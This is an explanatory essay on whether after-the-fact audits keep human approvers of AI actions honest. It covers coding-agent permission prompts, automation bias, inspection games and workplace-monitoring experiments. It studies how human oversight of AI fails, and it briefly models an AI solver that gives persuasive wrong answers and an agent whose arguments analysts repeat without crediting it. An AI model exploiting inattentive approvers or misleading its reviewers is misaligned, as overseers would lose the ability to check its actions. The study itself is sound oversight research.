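# Auditing Human Approvers: Does After-the-Fact Review Keep Their Approvals Honest?

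## What an approval is meant to show, and how approvers stop checking

Auditing human approvers means reviewing a sample of the things people have approved to find out whether they should have approved them and whether they looked at them first. The subject has grown with artificial intelligence (AI), because many AI systems propose an action, decision or label that takes effect only after a person, called the approver, consents. The auditor may be a person or another system.

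An approval is useful only if other people can infer something from it. If the approver examined the item and judged it acceptable, the approval is honest and others can rely on it. An approver who consents without examining the item is rubber-stamping, but the log entry looks the same because it records only the approver's name, the time and the approval.

One kind of approver is the user of an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out a task in many steps by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Before a step that could do damage, the agent stops until the user allows or denies it. Another kind is the official or professional who signs off a decision that an AI system has supported, as when a doctor confirms a suggested diagnosis. The third, less obvious kind is the rater, who judges a model's answers and whose judgements become training data.

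Those judgements are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or score a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer. The developers then adjust the original model until its answers score well with the second model, so the original model learns to do whatever the raters rewarded, whether they judged carefully or not.

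A careless approval has very different consequences for these approvers. The agent's user may lose their own files. The official's mistake affects a patient or a claimant, and the rater's goes unnoticed among thousands of other labels.

### Three failures that leave the same record

Suppose an agent asks permission to run a clean-up script that will delete a folder of unsaved work, and the user approves it. The user may not have looked at the command, may have read it without being able to tell that the script deletes anything, or may have understood it and thought the folder was probably backed up. The log shows the same approval in each case, so an auditor who finds that the folder was deleted still doesn't know which of these happened.

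The difference matters because an audit can reduce some of these failures but has little effect on others. Not looking is mostly a decision about effort. If approvers believe that someone may check any given approval later, and that the result will have consequences, they have a reason to look at everything they approve. This deterrence effect is best suited to approvers who don't look.

The prospect of an audit does not make an approver check any better if they are already trying but cannot see the error. The audit itself can still help, because the auditor can correct the bad items in the sample, tell the approver what they missed, or tell whoever designed the screen that the screen leaves out a fact the approver needs.

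When an approver sees an error and approves the work anyway, the motive matters. Someone who knowingly cuts a corner to meet a deadline has good reason to fear an audit. Someone who thinks the auditor's rule is silly will also be counted as failing the audit, but that failure reflects a disagreement about the standard.

### Not looking

The most direct test of agent users comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its coding agent, Claude Code, long asked users for approval by default before running commands or changing files. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an automated check would take over most of these approvals. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents its evidence for the change.

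Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, in which they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran either way. The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The check stopped 800 that the testers had let through, the testers stopped 6 that the check had allowed, and neither stopped 110.

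The testers also got worse over the course of a session. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's block rate stayed flat.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. This general awareness, which is about as much as staff would learn from a notice saying "we may monitor your work", did not make them vigilant about permission prompts. Anthropic describes no group of testers who knew that their approvals were being tested, so it is unclear whether a specific warning would have worked better.

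The exact numbers are uncertain for several reasons. Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. Some may have seen the danger but approved the command anyway because they assumed nothing in a test environment could be harmed, and Anthropic's yes-or-no record would not distinguish them from testers who missed the danger. The fall from 17% to 5% also compares different people, because each tester met only one dangerous command. Testers who had got through 50 prompts before theirs arrived may have been the ones who clicked faster. Still, it would take many such corrections to make 13.6% a good result.

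Figures from real use support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts; Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) put the share at 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for the work ahead. Many users have stopped approving individual commands at all, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

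Developers describe much the same thing. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 107 more about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because people seldom admit this. The interviewees blamed familiarity, tiredness and the number of requests. One said that careful checking defeats the point of a faster tool when "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

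*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) gives little support for the idea that rubber-stamping is a trait of careless people, whom an auditor could find and watch. In its survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference well within chance. A developer who reviews code carefully can still approve commands without close review.

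Knowing about the danger did not seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because the heaviest users probably hear more of these stories and click through more prompts. These self-reports from a single survey cannot show that awareness makes anyone careless, but they suggest that a training session on the risks would not be enough. Only 20% of respondents reported logging or auditing agent actions, so in most of these workplaces a later reviewer might find little to review.

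Some of this inattention comes from a lack of time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would take even the non-technical staff half of their working week. An audit can change how approvers direct their attention, but it cannot give them more time, so an approver with more items than anyone could read will have to skip some whatever the penalty.

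### Looking without seeing the error

Automation bias is the common tendency to follow an automated system's output without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that audit software, describes the two kinds of mistake the bias produces: people follow wrong advice (errors of commission), and they miss problems the system did not flag (errors of omission).

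Approvers stop checking partly out of laziness. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort, and also when they held a more favourable view of AI. An audit could plausibly push approvers to make the effort, but it would do much less to change their belief that the machine is usually right, particularly when that belief is accurate.

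In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues studied what happens when an AI system stops giving correct recommendations. The paper describes the 48 participants as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI system that they were told had reached 96% accuracy in validation. The researchers had in fact set the recommendations by hand. They made 90% correct for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the ten after that, and none for the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning.

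The participants' accuracy fell along with the machine's, from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned without being prompted that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed it.

Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the recommendation, and could then revise it. Designers call this cognitive forcing. *Trusting the Tool* summarizes earlier research that found it reduces over-reliance, but it did not do so here. In the last block, the people who decided first were right 52% of the time, and those who saw the recommendation first were right 65% of the time. This result gives no evidence that deciding first helps, and with 24 people in each group it is only weak evidence that it does harm.

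The accuracy of the participants' first answers did not fall significantly across the four blocks, so the participants could judge heart sounds about as well at the end as at the beginning. But they failed to notice the malfunction, and some gave up a correct first answer. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants came to doubt themselves before they doubted the system, since confidence in their own first answers dropped sooner than their trust in the system.

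The threat of an audit probably would not have helped the participants, because they were already listening to the recordings and could replay them as often as they liked. Prompt feedback on a few of their wrong answers might have helped more by showing them that the errors came from the advice, but the experiment did not test this. It was also a laboratory task with a rapid, steady decline and no patient in the room, so a real malfunction might be easier to notice, or much harder.

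Experience protects people only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of images rated correctly fell from 80% to about 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. That system was also a simulation, and ten correct suggestions in a row built the readers' trust before the errors began.

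The simpler problem for agent users is often that the screen lacks the information they need. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products consist of a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, where the command looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do to the user's files. That paper examined 290 reports about agents and files, and the user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had switched prompts off, so actions ran without one. In 31, a prompt appeared but was uninformative. On that rough count, not looking is a bigger problem than uninformative prompts, but the two reinforce each other, since people soon stop reading prompts that tell them nothing.

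### Seeing the error and approving anyway

This failure is the hardest to detect as it happens, because detecting it requires knowing what the approver understood. Yan's experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) comes closest to a clean test. The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the day's task required, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Every prompt described the action in plain language and gave the amount, recipient or data involved.

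The 34 people who decided on each action individually approved 40% of the overreach. They were evidently reading the prompts, because they approved 94% of the actions the task required and spent about eight seconds on each prompt. But 30 of them let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for, while only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Many presumably thought the phone call was a good idea. Yan counts it as overreach because it fell outside the task, and an auditor using the same rule would fault those 30 people for a choice they might defend.

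Asking approvers for their reasons may not help an auditor sort out such cases. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts work through a data set with an AI agent. On each of several judgement calls, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts went with the agent's choice on 86% of the analytical decisions. When they had to justify their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent. None of these choices was an error, since both options were defensible. But a reviewer would take a fluent written justification as proof of independent thought, even when it repeats the agent's arguments.

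### What a high approval rate can and cannot prove

The log does not distinguish these failures, and the only number it supplies is the share of items approved. By itself, even a 97% approval rate is very weak evidence of failure, because the rate depends on how many items deserved rejection.

Call that share *b*. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of bad items that the approver rejects, and *f* the share of good items that the approver rejects by mistake. Then

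approval rate = (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) + *b*(1 − *c*).

If one item in a hundred is bad, an approver who checks everything and never errs approves 99%, while one who never looks approves 100%. An ordinary rate of mistaken rejections would change the approval rate by much more than that one percentage point.

People who are checking can still have a high approval rate. In Yan's experiment, the people who decided on every action blocked 60% of the overreach, and their overall approval rate was only about 73% because overreach was so common in the simulated day. If only one action in a hundred had been overreach and their habits had stayed the same, they would have approved about 94%, which is roughly the figure Anthropic reported in March.

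Anthropic concedes that most permission prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Its comparison with plans suggests that users approve commands by reflex, since they do push back on some things, but there is far more to disagree with in a plan than in a one-line command, and rejecting a plan may only mean "do it another way". The 1,053 testers provide much stronger evidence, because the command they saw was dangerous by design and everyone who approved it was wrong. To measure a catch rate, an auditor needs items known to deserve rejection, and can get them by judging a sample of real items again or by planting errors among them.

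A lower approval rate isn't a sign of better checking either. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the machine was right 90% of the time and the participants who could overrule it were right 81% of the time, so some of their disagreements with it were mistakes. An approver who wanted to look vigilant could also deny three prompts in every hundred at random, and the log would show the same 97% approval rate.

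## How much auditing it takes to make checking worthwhile

If approvers weigh only the effort of checking against the risk of a penalty, a short calculation shows how large the penalty must be, or how much auditing is needed, to make checking the better choice.

### The calculation

Let *c* now be the approver's cost of checking one item, not the catch rate. The audit rate *a* is the share of approvals the auditor reviews, and *b* is still the share of items that deserve rejection. When the auditor reviews a wrong approval, they recognise it as wrong with probability *d*, and the approver then incurs a penalty *S*. Assume for now that an approver who checks an item always sees any error in it.

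In an outcome audit, the auditor asks whether the approver should have approved the item. Someone who rubber-stamps pays the penalty only if the item is bad, the auditor happens to pick it, and the auditor spots the problem. Multiplying these chances gives the expected penalty for each unexamined item, so a self-interested approver checks only if

*a* × *b* × *d* × *S* > *c*.

Suppose a check takes one minute of a person's time at $30 an hour, so *c* is $0.50. If 1% of items are bad, and the auditor reviews 5% of approvals and spots 80% of the wrong ones among them, the chance that an unexamined approval leads to a penalty is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.0004, or one in 2,500. A rubber-stamper therefore skips an average of 2,500 checks per penalty, saving $1,250 worth of effort, so the penalty must exceed $1,250 to make checking worthwhile.

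A process audit works with a much smaller penalty. The auditor asks whether the approver did the required checking, whatever the result, for instance whether they opened the supporting documents. Skipping the check is a failure even when the item was fine, so *b* drops out of the calculation. If the auditor recognises a skipped check 80% of the time, one unexamined approval in 25 leads to a penalty, and any penalty above $12.50 is enough to make checking worthwhile.

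The auditor can also raise the number of bad items by planting errors among the real ones. If planted errors make up 2% of the items and the auditor scores every one of them, a rubber-stamper fails once in 50 items, so the penalty only has to exceed $25.

Outcome audits therefore deter least where errors are rare. With the other numbers unchanged, a $125 penalty would be enough if one item in ten were bad, but if one in a thousand were, the penalty would have to be $12,500. As an AI system improves, the same outcome audit gives approvers less reason to check its work. More auditing may not fix this. If the largest penalty available is $50 and 1% of items are bad, even auditing every approval would cost the rubber-stamper an average of only 40 cents an item, less than the 50 cents saved by not checking. A process audit with the same $50 penalty would deter rubber-stamping at any audit rate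 above 1.25%.

Process audits encourage only what the auditor can observe, and an approver can open every document without reading any. If the auditor's chance of recognising a skipped check falls from 80% to 5%, the penalty needed to make checking worthwhile rises from $12.50 to $200.

If 1% of items are bad and each check costs 50 cents, checking pays off for the employer only if a wrong approval does more than $50 of damage. If the damage is less than that, an audit that forced everyone to check would waste money, and it might be better to drop the approval step.

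An approver can also avoid the penalty without looking by rejecting everything. The user of an AI agent wants the work done and would hardly be tempted to do this, but an official who gets the same salary either way might be. In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2010) works through a version of this problem in which Ann, who owns a restaurant, hires Bob to count the till each night and report any mismatch with the bills. If Ann pays a bonus for mismatches, Bob will report one without counting. If she pays the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count either. Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till now and then. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none, so he has to count to know which answer will get him paid. Similarly, an auditor should score an approver's rejections of good items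 as well as approvals of planted errors.

### Why employers can't simply raise the penalty

This reasoning goes back to *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968), which assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. Offenders who are indifferent to risk then respond only to the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. Halving the audit rate and doubling the penalty would leave their behaviour unchanged and save money on auditors. If nothing else mattered, the cheapest policy would be to audit almost nothing and make the penalty very large.

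Employers don't rely on rare checks and severe punishments. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, give the example of expense claims, which many firms inspect one by one. One reason they offer is that American and English courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty well above the damage done. But they suspect that social limits matter more, because managers are reluctant to impose a punishment that seems out of proportion to the offence, and threats aimed at a few dishonest employees can antagonise the rest.

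A fine of $1,250 for one careless click would run into all of these limits. Dismissal is easier to impose, because courts don't usually treat it as a penalty, but people are seldom dismissed over one failed audit. Suppose the approver's job is worth $20,000 more to them than their next best option, and each failed audit carries a 2% chance of dismissal. The expected loss from a failed audit is then $400, which is more than enough for the process audit or the planted errors in the example, but less than a third of what the outcome audit needs.

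### Why inspectors randomise

So far the audit rate has been fixed, but auditors can change it, and they would rather not spend time on reviews that find nothing. Inspection games are mathematical models of this situation, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may be tempted to break a rule. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys their uses, which began with arms control and now include auditing and accounting.

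*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives the example of ticket checks on public transport in Munich. If inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would pay and the checks would be a waste of money. If the inspectors then stopped checking, passengers would stop paying and checks would be worthwhile again. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice, so in equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone, both act randomly. The inspector checks each passenger with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine, which makes paying and dodging cost the same on average. With a €3 fare and a €60 fine, for instance, that probability is 5%. The approver's calculation is the same, with the effort of checking in place of the fare.

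The same number of checks achieves less when people can predict them. The fines in Munich brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost, and Avenhaus thinks one reason was that habitual fare-dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets. Auditors who review approvals afterwards have an advantage, because approvers have to decide before knowing whether an item will be audited. The auditors lose that advantage if approvers know that they review only large claims or only Monday's files.

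A fixed quota of audits causes a related problem. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector with a limited number of visits, which the other side can count. Once the visits are used up, the other side can commit a violation without risk of inspection. Suppose the inspector has one visit to make within four weeks, and the penalty equals the gain from a successful violation. Under von Stengel's formula, the visit has a one-in-five chance of falling in each of the first three weeks and a two-in-five chance of falling in the last, because an early visit leaves the later weeks unguarded. An office that audits ten files a month and reports each result immediately is in a similar position. It could avoid the problem by deciding independently for each file whether to audit it, so that approvers can't infer from the tenth audit whether there will be an eleventh.

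Harsher penalties can also reduce auditing when auditors decide how much they audit. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model two AI systems, a solver that may produce a persuasive wrong answer and an auditor that may review it. In the equilibrium of their basic model, the share of good answers depends on what the auditor stands to gain or lose, not on the solver's penalty. If the auditor loses 1 point for each review, gains 10 for each catch and loses nothing extra for false alarms, reviewing is worthwhile only when more than one answer in ten is bad. Doubling what the solver stands to lose halves the amount of auditing and leaves the share of bad answers at 10%. Agarwal and colleagues note that this equilibrium is generally unstable, so it doesn't predict how people in an office would behave, but human auditors might plausibly lose interest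 after months of clean files.

The remedy in this literature is for the inspector to commit in advance. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector can announce a random schedule and is certain to keep to it, the other side obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. This is a good reason to make the audit rate a standing rule that auditors cannot relax when they stop finding problems.

### Conscience and impulse

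In *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) call the self-interested person in these models a "rational cheater". Rational cheaters check more when the audit rate rises, and those with the most to lose from dismissal need the least auditing. Nagin and colleagues compare this account with two others, treating them as different settings of one general model rather than as strict rivals.

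In the conscience model, people get satisfaction from acting as a good doctor or a careful reviewer should. This can enter the calculation as an amount *g* that the approver gains from doing the job properly:

*a* × *b* × *d* × *S* + *g* > *c*.

Approvers whose *g* is above 50 cents check every item without being audited, so auditing can't make them check more. It may make them check less if they take heavy monitoring as a sign that their managers expect them to cheat. Suppose *g* is 55 cents and the employer introduces the outcome audit from the example with a $50 penalty. The audit adds an expected penalty of 2 cents per item. If it also offends the approver enough to reduce *g* by 10 cents, the total falls to 47 cents, which is too little to make checking worthwhile.

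The impulse-control model is based on the observation that people give far too much weight to whatever comes soonest. Skipping a check saves effort now, while the penalty may be weeks away. More auditing does little to deter such people if it only raises the chance of eventual dismissal, but a small, prompt penalty can. For an approver who counts next month's penalty at a tenth of its value, the process audit in the example needs a penalty of $125 rather than $12.50.

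An employer should respond to rational cheaters with a higher audit rate or a larger penalty, and to impulsive people with faster audit results. Conscientious people mostly need their managers not to insult them. Any large group of approvers probably contains all three types. Nagin and colleagues tested these ideas in call centres, where many employees cheated more when auditing fell and many others did not respond at all.

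### What approvers believe and what they can do

Approvers act on the audit rate they believe they face, which may differ from the true rate used in the calculation. The call-centre employees knew that their employer checked some of their calls, but had to infer how many from the deductions in their pay. Nagin and colleagues estimate that at an audit rate of 10%, an employee who cheated a little would still have a one-in-four chance of a week without deductions. The chance of three such employees all avoiding deductions that week would be under 2%, so if they compared notes and found that none had lost pay, they would have good reason to suspect that the checks had stopped.

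An outcome audit gives approvers much less information about whether anyone is checking. In the example, someone who rubber-stamps 50 items a day for ten weeks has a 37% chance of never receiving a penalty, so an approver with a clean record can hardly tell a 5% audit rate from no auditing. The process audit would have about an 87% chance of catching the same person on the first day. An employer could make an outcome audit more visible by also telling approvers about the audits they passed. *Managerial Attention and Worker Performance* (Halac and Prat, 2016) gives a theoretical reason to think this matters. In its model, workers who go a long time without recognition start to doubt that the manager is paying attention, and their effort declines.

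Announcing the audit rate may help too, but perhaps not for long. People tend to overweight a rare loss when someone describes it to them. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* cites an experiment in which 83% of participants chose a certain loss of 5 over a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. But in practice, frequent mild punishments tend to work better than rare severe ones, perhaps because people who keep getting away with something stop believing in the threat.

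Approvers sometimes fail to look without deciding to. Their attention can drift after the fortieth routine item, and the penalty has no influence at that moment. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approving every decision turns into rubber-stamping as the volume grows, though this is a general observation rather than an experimental result. The decline among Anthropic's testers over a session is consistent with this, but they may equally have decided that the prompts weren't worth reading. An audit could still reduce lapses indirectly if it gave approvers a reason to take breaks or ask for a shorter queue.

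Finally, looking doesn't always reveal the error. Let *k* be the chance that an approver who looks at a bad item recognises it. The condition for an outcome audit, leaving conscience aside, becomes

*a* × *b* × *d* × *k* × *S* > *c*.

If looking reveals half of the errors, the necessary penalty doubles to $2,500. If looking reveals none of them (*k* = 0), which may happen when the screen shows a one-line command and nothing about its effects, no penalty is large enough to make checking worthwhile. A process audit would still get this approver to open and read every request. The approver would then pass the audit while continuing to approve bad requests.

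## Do workers take more care when their work is spot-checked

If people weigh effort against risk in this way, they should take less care when audits seem to have become rare. Nagin and colleagues could test this on ordinary employees because a fundraising company secretly changed how much of its checking the staff could see.

### When the checks seemed to stop

The company ran 16 call centres that asked people to pledge money to non-profit organisations. Callers earned a bonus for exceeding their pledge target, and the company paid it before the money arrived, so a caller could profit by reporting a pledge that nobody had made. To discourage this, head office phoned back a share of the supposed donors, usually within hours. At the end of each week it told callers and their supervisors which pledges had failed, and deducted them from the callers' pay. Each call-back cost as much as the original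 call, so the chief executive wanted to know how few the company could make and still discourage false reports.

Some pledges failed because donors changed their minds, so the company counted a call as suspicious only if the number was disconnected, the person denied pledging, or the person had only wanted information.

Over the previous 60 weeks, the company had lowered its audit rate from 25% to 10% at every site. In June 1994 it cut the rate to 5% at 12 sites. At the other four it phoned back 25% of donors but reported only some of the results, so callers saw what looked like a lower audit rate. This apparent rate started at 0%, 2%, 5% or 10%, depending on the site, and the company changed it at three of the four sites about halfway through the 14-week experiment. Neither the callers nor their supervisors knew about the experiment. The unreported call-backs let the company measure cheating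 even where staff saw no auditing.

At a visible rate of zero, there were about 3 more suspicious calls per 100 verified pledges than at a visible rate of 25%. This was a large increase, since the average was about 2 per 100. Within the four experimental sites, visible rates between 2% and 15% added less than one suspicious call per 100. Across all 16 sites, a 5% rate added 1.9, so the results don't show cheating falling steadily as auditing increases. The clearest difference is between some auditing and none, but it depends on the only two sites that ever had a visible rate of zero.

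Low audit rates worked surprisingly well given how mild the immediate penalty was. At a visible audit rate of 10%, a caller who invented ten pledges would lose credit for only one of them on average. The company could dismiss callers with unusually many suspicious calls, but it did not discipline anyone heavily for a few. Fear of dismissal may have restrained some callers, and others presumably didn't want to lie.

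### Who took advantage

Nagin and colleagues had surveyed callers at the four experimental sites just before the experiment, so they could follow individuals. For each suspicious call in the first week that the company knew about but did not report, a caller made about 1.3 suspicious calls in the second week. Reported calls had no detectable effect.

This alone might only mean that the same callers cheat every week. The researchers therefore made a second estimate using the differences in visible audit rates, which the company had assigned to the four sites at random. They still found 0.7 to 0.8 extra suspicious calls for each one that a caller had got away with. Innocent failures, where the donor had changed their mind, did not rise at the zero-audit site, which also suggests that callers there had become less honest and had not just been unlucky.

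Many callers did not respond. At the zero-audit site, 16 of the 39 surveyed callers made more suspicious calls in the second week than in the first. That number probably exaggerates the response, because 9 of 27 did the same at the site where the visible rate had stayed at 10%. Most of the cheating came from a few people. In a typical week the median caller made almost no suspicious calls, while callers near the top of the distribution made about three to ten. An employer who looked only at the average could mistake this for a modest problem across the whole staff.

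Callers with a lower opinion of the company made more suspicious calls after earlier ones went undetected. The survey asked whether the company cared about them, whether it took advantage of them and whether it was a good place to work. Among callers with a less favourable view than the median, each undetected suspicious call was followed by 1.60 more the next week, compared with 0.89 among the rest. The survey came before the experiment, so callers could not have adjusted their answers to excuse what they did during it. But the experiment didn't vary callers' attitudes, so the result doesn't show that treating staff better would make them more honest. People inclined to cheat may also be inclined to think badly of their employer.

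Callers who thought it would be hard to find an equivalent job responded more strongly to getting away with a suspicious call. They made 1.31 more suspicious calls the next week, compared with 0.73 more among callers who expected to find another job easily. The rational-cheater theory predicts the opposite, since callers with more to lose from dismissal should be more cautious. Nagin and colleagues speculate that some of these callers expected difficulty finding a job because they knew their poor impulse control was likely to get them into trouble with employers. Whatever the reason, an employer can't assume that people who need their jobs will need less auditing.

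The company paid about what its callers could earn elsewhere, turnover was high, and callers spoke to each donor only once. A doctor who signs off on diagnoses probably has stronger professional reasons to be careful than a caller who stays for a few months.

### What happens to the work nobody audits

In the call centres, the company audited what it was worried about. Most jobs also include duties that an audit leaves out, and people may neglect those while they improve what the auditor measures. Belot and Schröder (2013) tested for this in *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*. They hired 91 students to identify the value and country of origin of 780 euro coins. The students took the coins home in four boxes and had to return them the next day at a time they had chosen.

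One group received €20 when they returned the coins, with no check on their work. The researchers told the other two groups that they would check one of the four boxes. In the lenient version, a student with more than 10 mistakes in that box lost €1. In the harsh version, a student with more than 2 mistakes lost €15.

The harsh audit reduced mistakes by 40%, while the lenient one did not improve the work. Under either audit, the share of students who returned the coins late rose by about 35%. Neither affected the share who stole, which was about 10%. The harsh audit combined a much larger penalty with a stricter standard, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

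Belot and Schröder think the students were retaliating against the researchers for showing distrust. Returning the coins late let the students do this without losing money, and it broke a weaker social norm than stealing. If they had resented the threat to their pay, lateness should have risen more under the harsh penalty, but the increase was similar in both groups.

The increase in lateness may have a more mundane explanation. Students in the unaudited group collected all their money when they returned the coins, whereas those in the audited groups had to come back later for part of it. This inconvenience was the same in both audited groups, and it made the appointment itself less rewarding. With about 30 students in each group, the increase may also amount to only a few people.

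Auditing can also make the audited work worse. In a field experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, Herz and Zihlmann (2025, *Adverse effects of control*) introduced a control mechanism into an existing working relationship. Performance fell, mainly on difficult tasks, while workers did the simple ones as well as before. The decline came mostly from people who had been working for reasons other than money when nobody was controlling them. An earlier version of the paper, *Adverse Effects of Monitoring* (2021), also reports that performance became more uniform because there were fewer high performers.

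One would expect this pattern if control crowds out goodwill, meaning that people who used to do more than the minimum stop once someone enforces the minimum. This is a particular concern for approval work because approvers are most useful on difficult items. An audit could plausibly make them better at catching obvious errors and worse at catching subtle ones. The overall catch rate might then rise, because obvious errors are usually more common, so an employer would need to measure the catch rate on difficult items separately to detect the problem.

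Monitoring doesn't always make workers do the rest of the job worse. *Conspicuous Monitoring and Remote Work* (Jensen, Lyons and colleagues, 2020) describes a field experiment in Kenya that made monitors' activity more visible to remote workers without changing the workers' pay or the monitoring technology. The workers improved on parts of the job that their pay did not directly reward. This result may differ from the coin experiment's because remote workers may take visible monitoring as a sign that someone is interested in their work, whereas the students had no reason to expect any checks on a one-day job.

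### Monitoring on average

The average effect is hard to interpret when results differ this much between workplaces, and two teams that calculated it disagree about whether it is slightly positive or zero. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, combined 73 samples totalling 17,512 people. Monitored people did somewhat better on their main tasks than unmonitored people, with a correlation of 0.11. If the two groups were the same size, a randomly chosen monitored worker would do better than a randomly chosen unmonitored one roughly 56% of the time. For a broader measure of performance that included learning and helpful behaviour outside the main task, the correlation was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Monitoring was more strongly correlated with stress, at 0.19.

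Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, analysed 70 samples and found no relationship between electronic monitoring and performance (a correlation of −0.01). Monitored employees were slightly more likely to misbehave, for instance by doing less than agreed or wasting the employer's resources. That correlation was only 0.09, and part of it may arise because employers have more reason to monitor staff who already misbehave.

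These averages are weak evidence against auditing approvals, because electronic monitoring covers everything from tracking location to recording typing speed. Ravid and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between monitoring and broad performance ranges from about −0.18 to 0.28 across most settings, so the kind of monitoring probably matters far more than whether there is any. They found no improvement in performance when employers gave no reason for monitoring. Monitoring for safety or administrative purposes had a correlation of 0.20 with performance on the main task, but the estimates are too uncertain to rank the different purposes with confidence. An employer who audits approvals loses little by explaining the audit's purpose.

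Periodic quality reviews are more like an audit of approvals than location tracking is. *The Invisible Eye*, which reports two field studies, found that call quality was better when less time passed between an employee's assessments. This is a correlation, so the frequent reviews may not have caused the better quality, but it agrees with the call-centre experiment.

### Whether the effect lasts

The coin job took a day and the call-centre experiment 14 weeks, which is too short to show how people behave once they are used to being checked. In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017) studied hand-washing in 71 hospital units over three and a half years. More than 5,200 nurses and other caregivers wore radio badges that recorded whether they used the soap or sanitiser dispenser when they entered a patient's room. This was in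 effect a process audit of every visit rather than a sample. The units started using the badges at different times, so the researchers could separate the effect of monitoring from general trends in hygiene.

Before the badges arrived, caregivers cleaned their hands on about 40% of the occasions when they should have, and afterwards on about 55%, according to RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* (2016). They still failed to do so almost half the time, even though the system recorded each lapse. Staats and colleagues also found that units with better hand-washing to begin with gained more from monitoring, which suggests that being watched does not mainly offend conscientious people.

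UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that hand-washing improved for 20 months under monitoring and then began to decline. After three years it had fallen back to its level in the first month of monitoring, which was still well above the level before monitoring began. An auditor who measured the effect after a year would have missed the decline.

Some units later gave up the badges but kept counting how often people used the dispensers. Compliance in these units had been about 46% before monitoring and was about 44% after the badges were dropped, so monitoring had evidently not created a lasting habit. The researchers suggest that the badges crowded out the caregivers' own motivation, leaving them with less of it than before once the external pressure was gone. But Hengchen Dai, one of the researchers, concedes in Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing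 is teaching about compliance* that they had no data on the underlying psychology. Staff may instead have concluded that management no longer cared about hand-washing.

The hospitals also didn't choose at random which units would stop. RFID Journal reports that 12 units stopped, typically after a year, when the budget ran out. A hospital that is short of money may also be cutting other things that affect hygiene. A fall of two percentage points in so few units is weak evidence that monitoring leaves people less careful than they were before it began. It is better evidence that the benefit disappears when monitoring ends, which matters to anyone hoping that a short trial of audits will teach approvers good habits.

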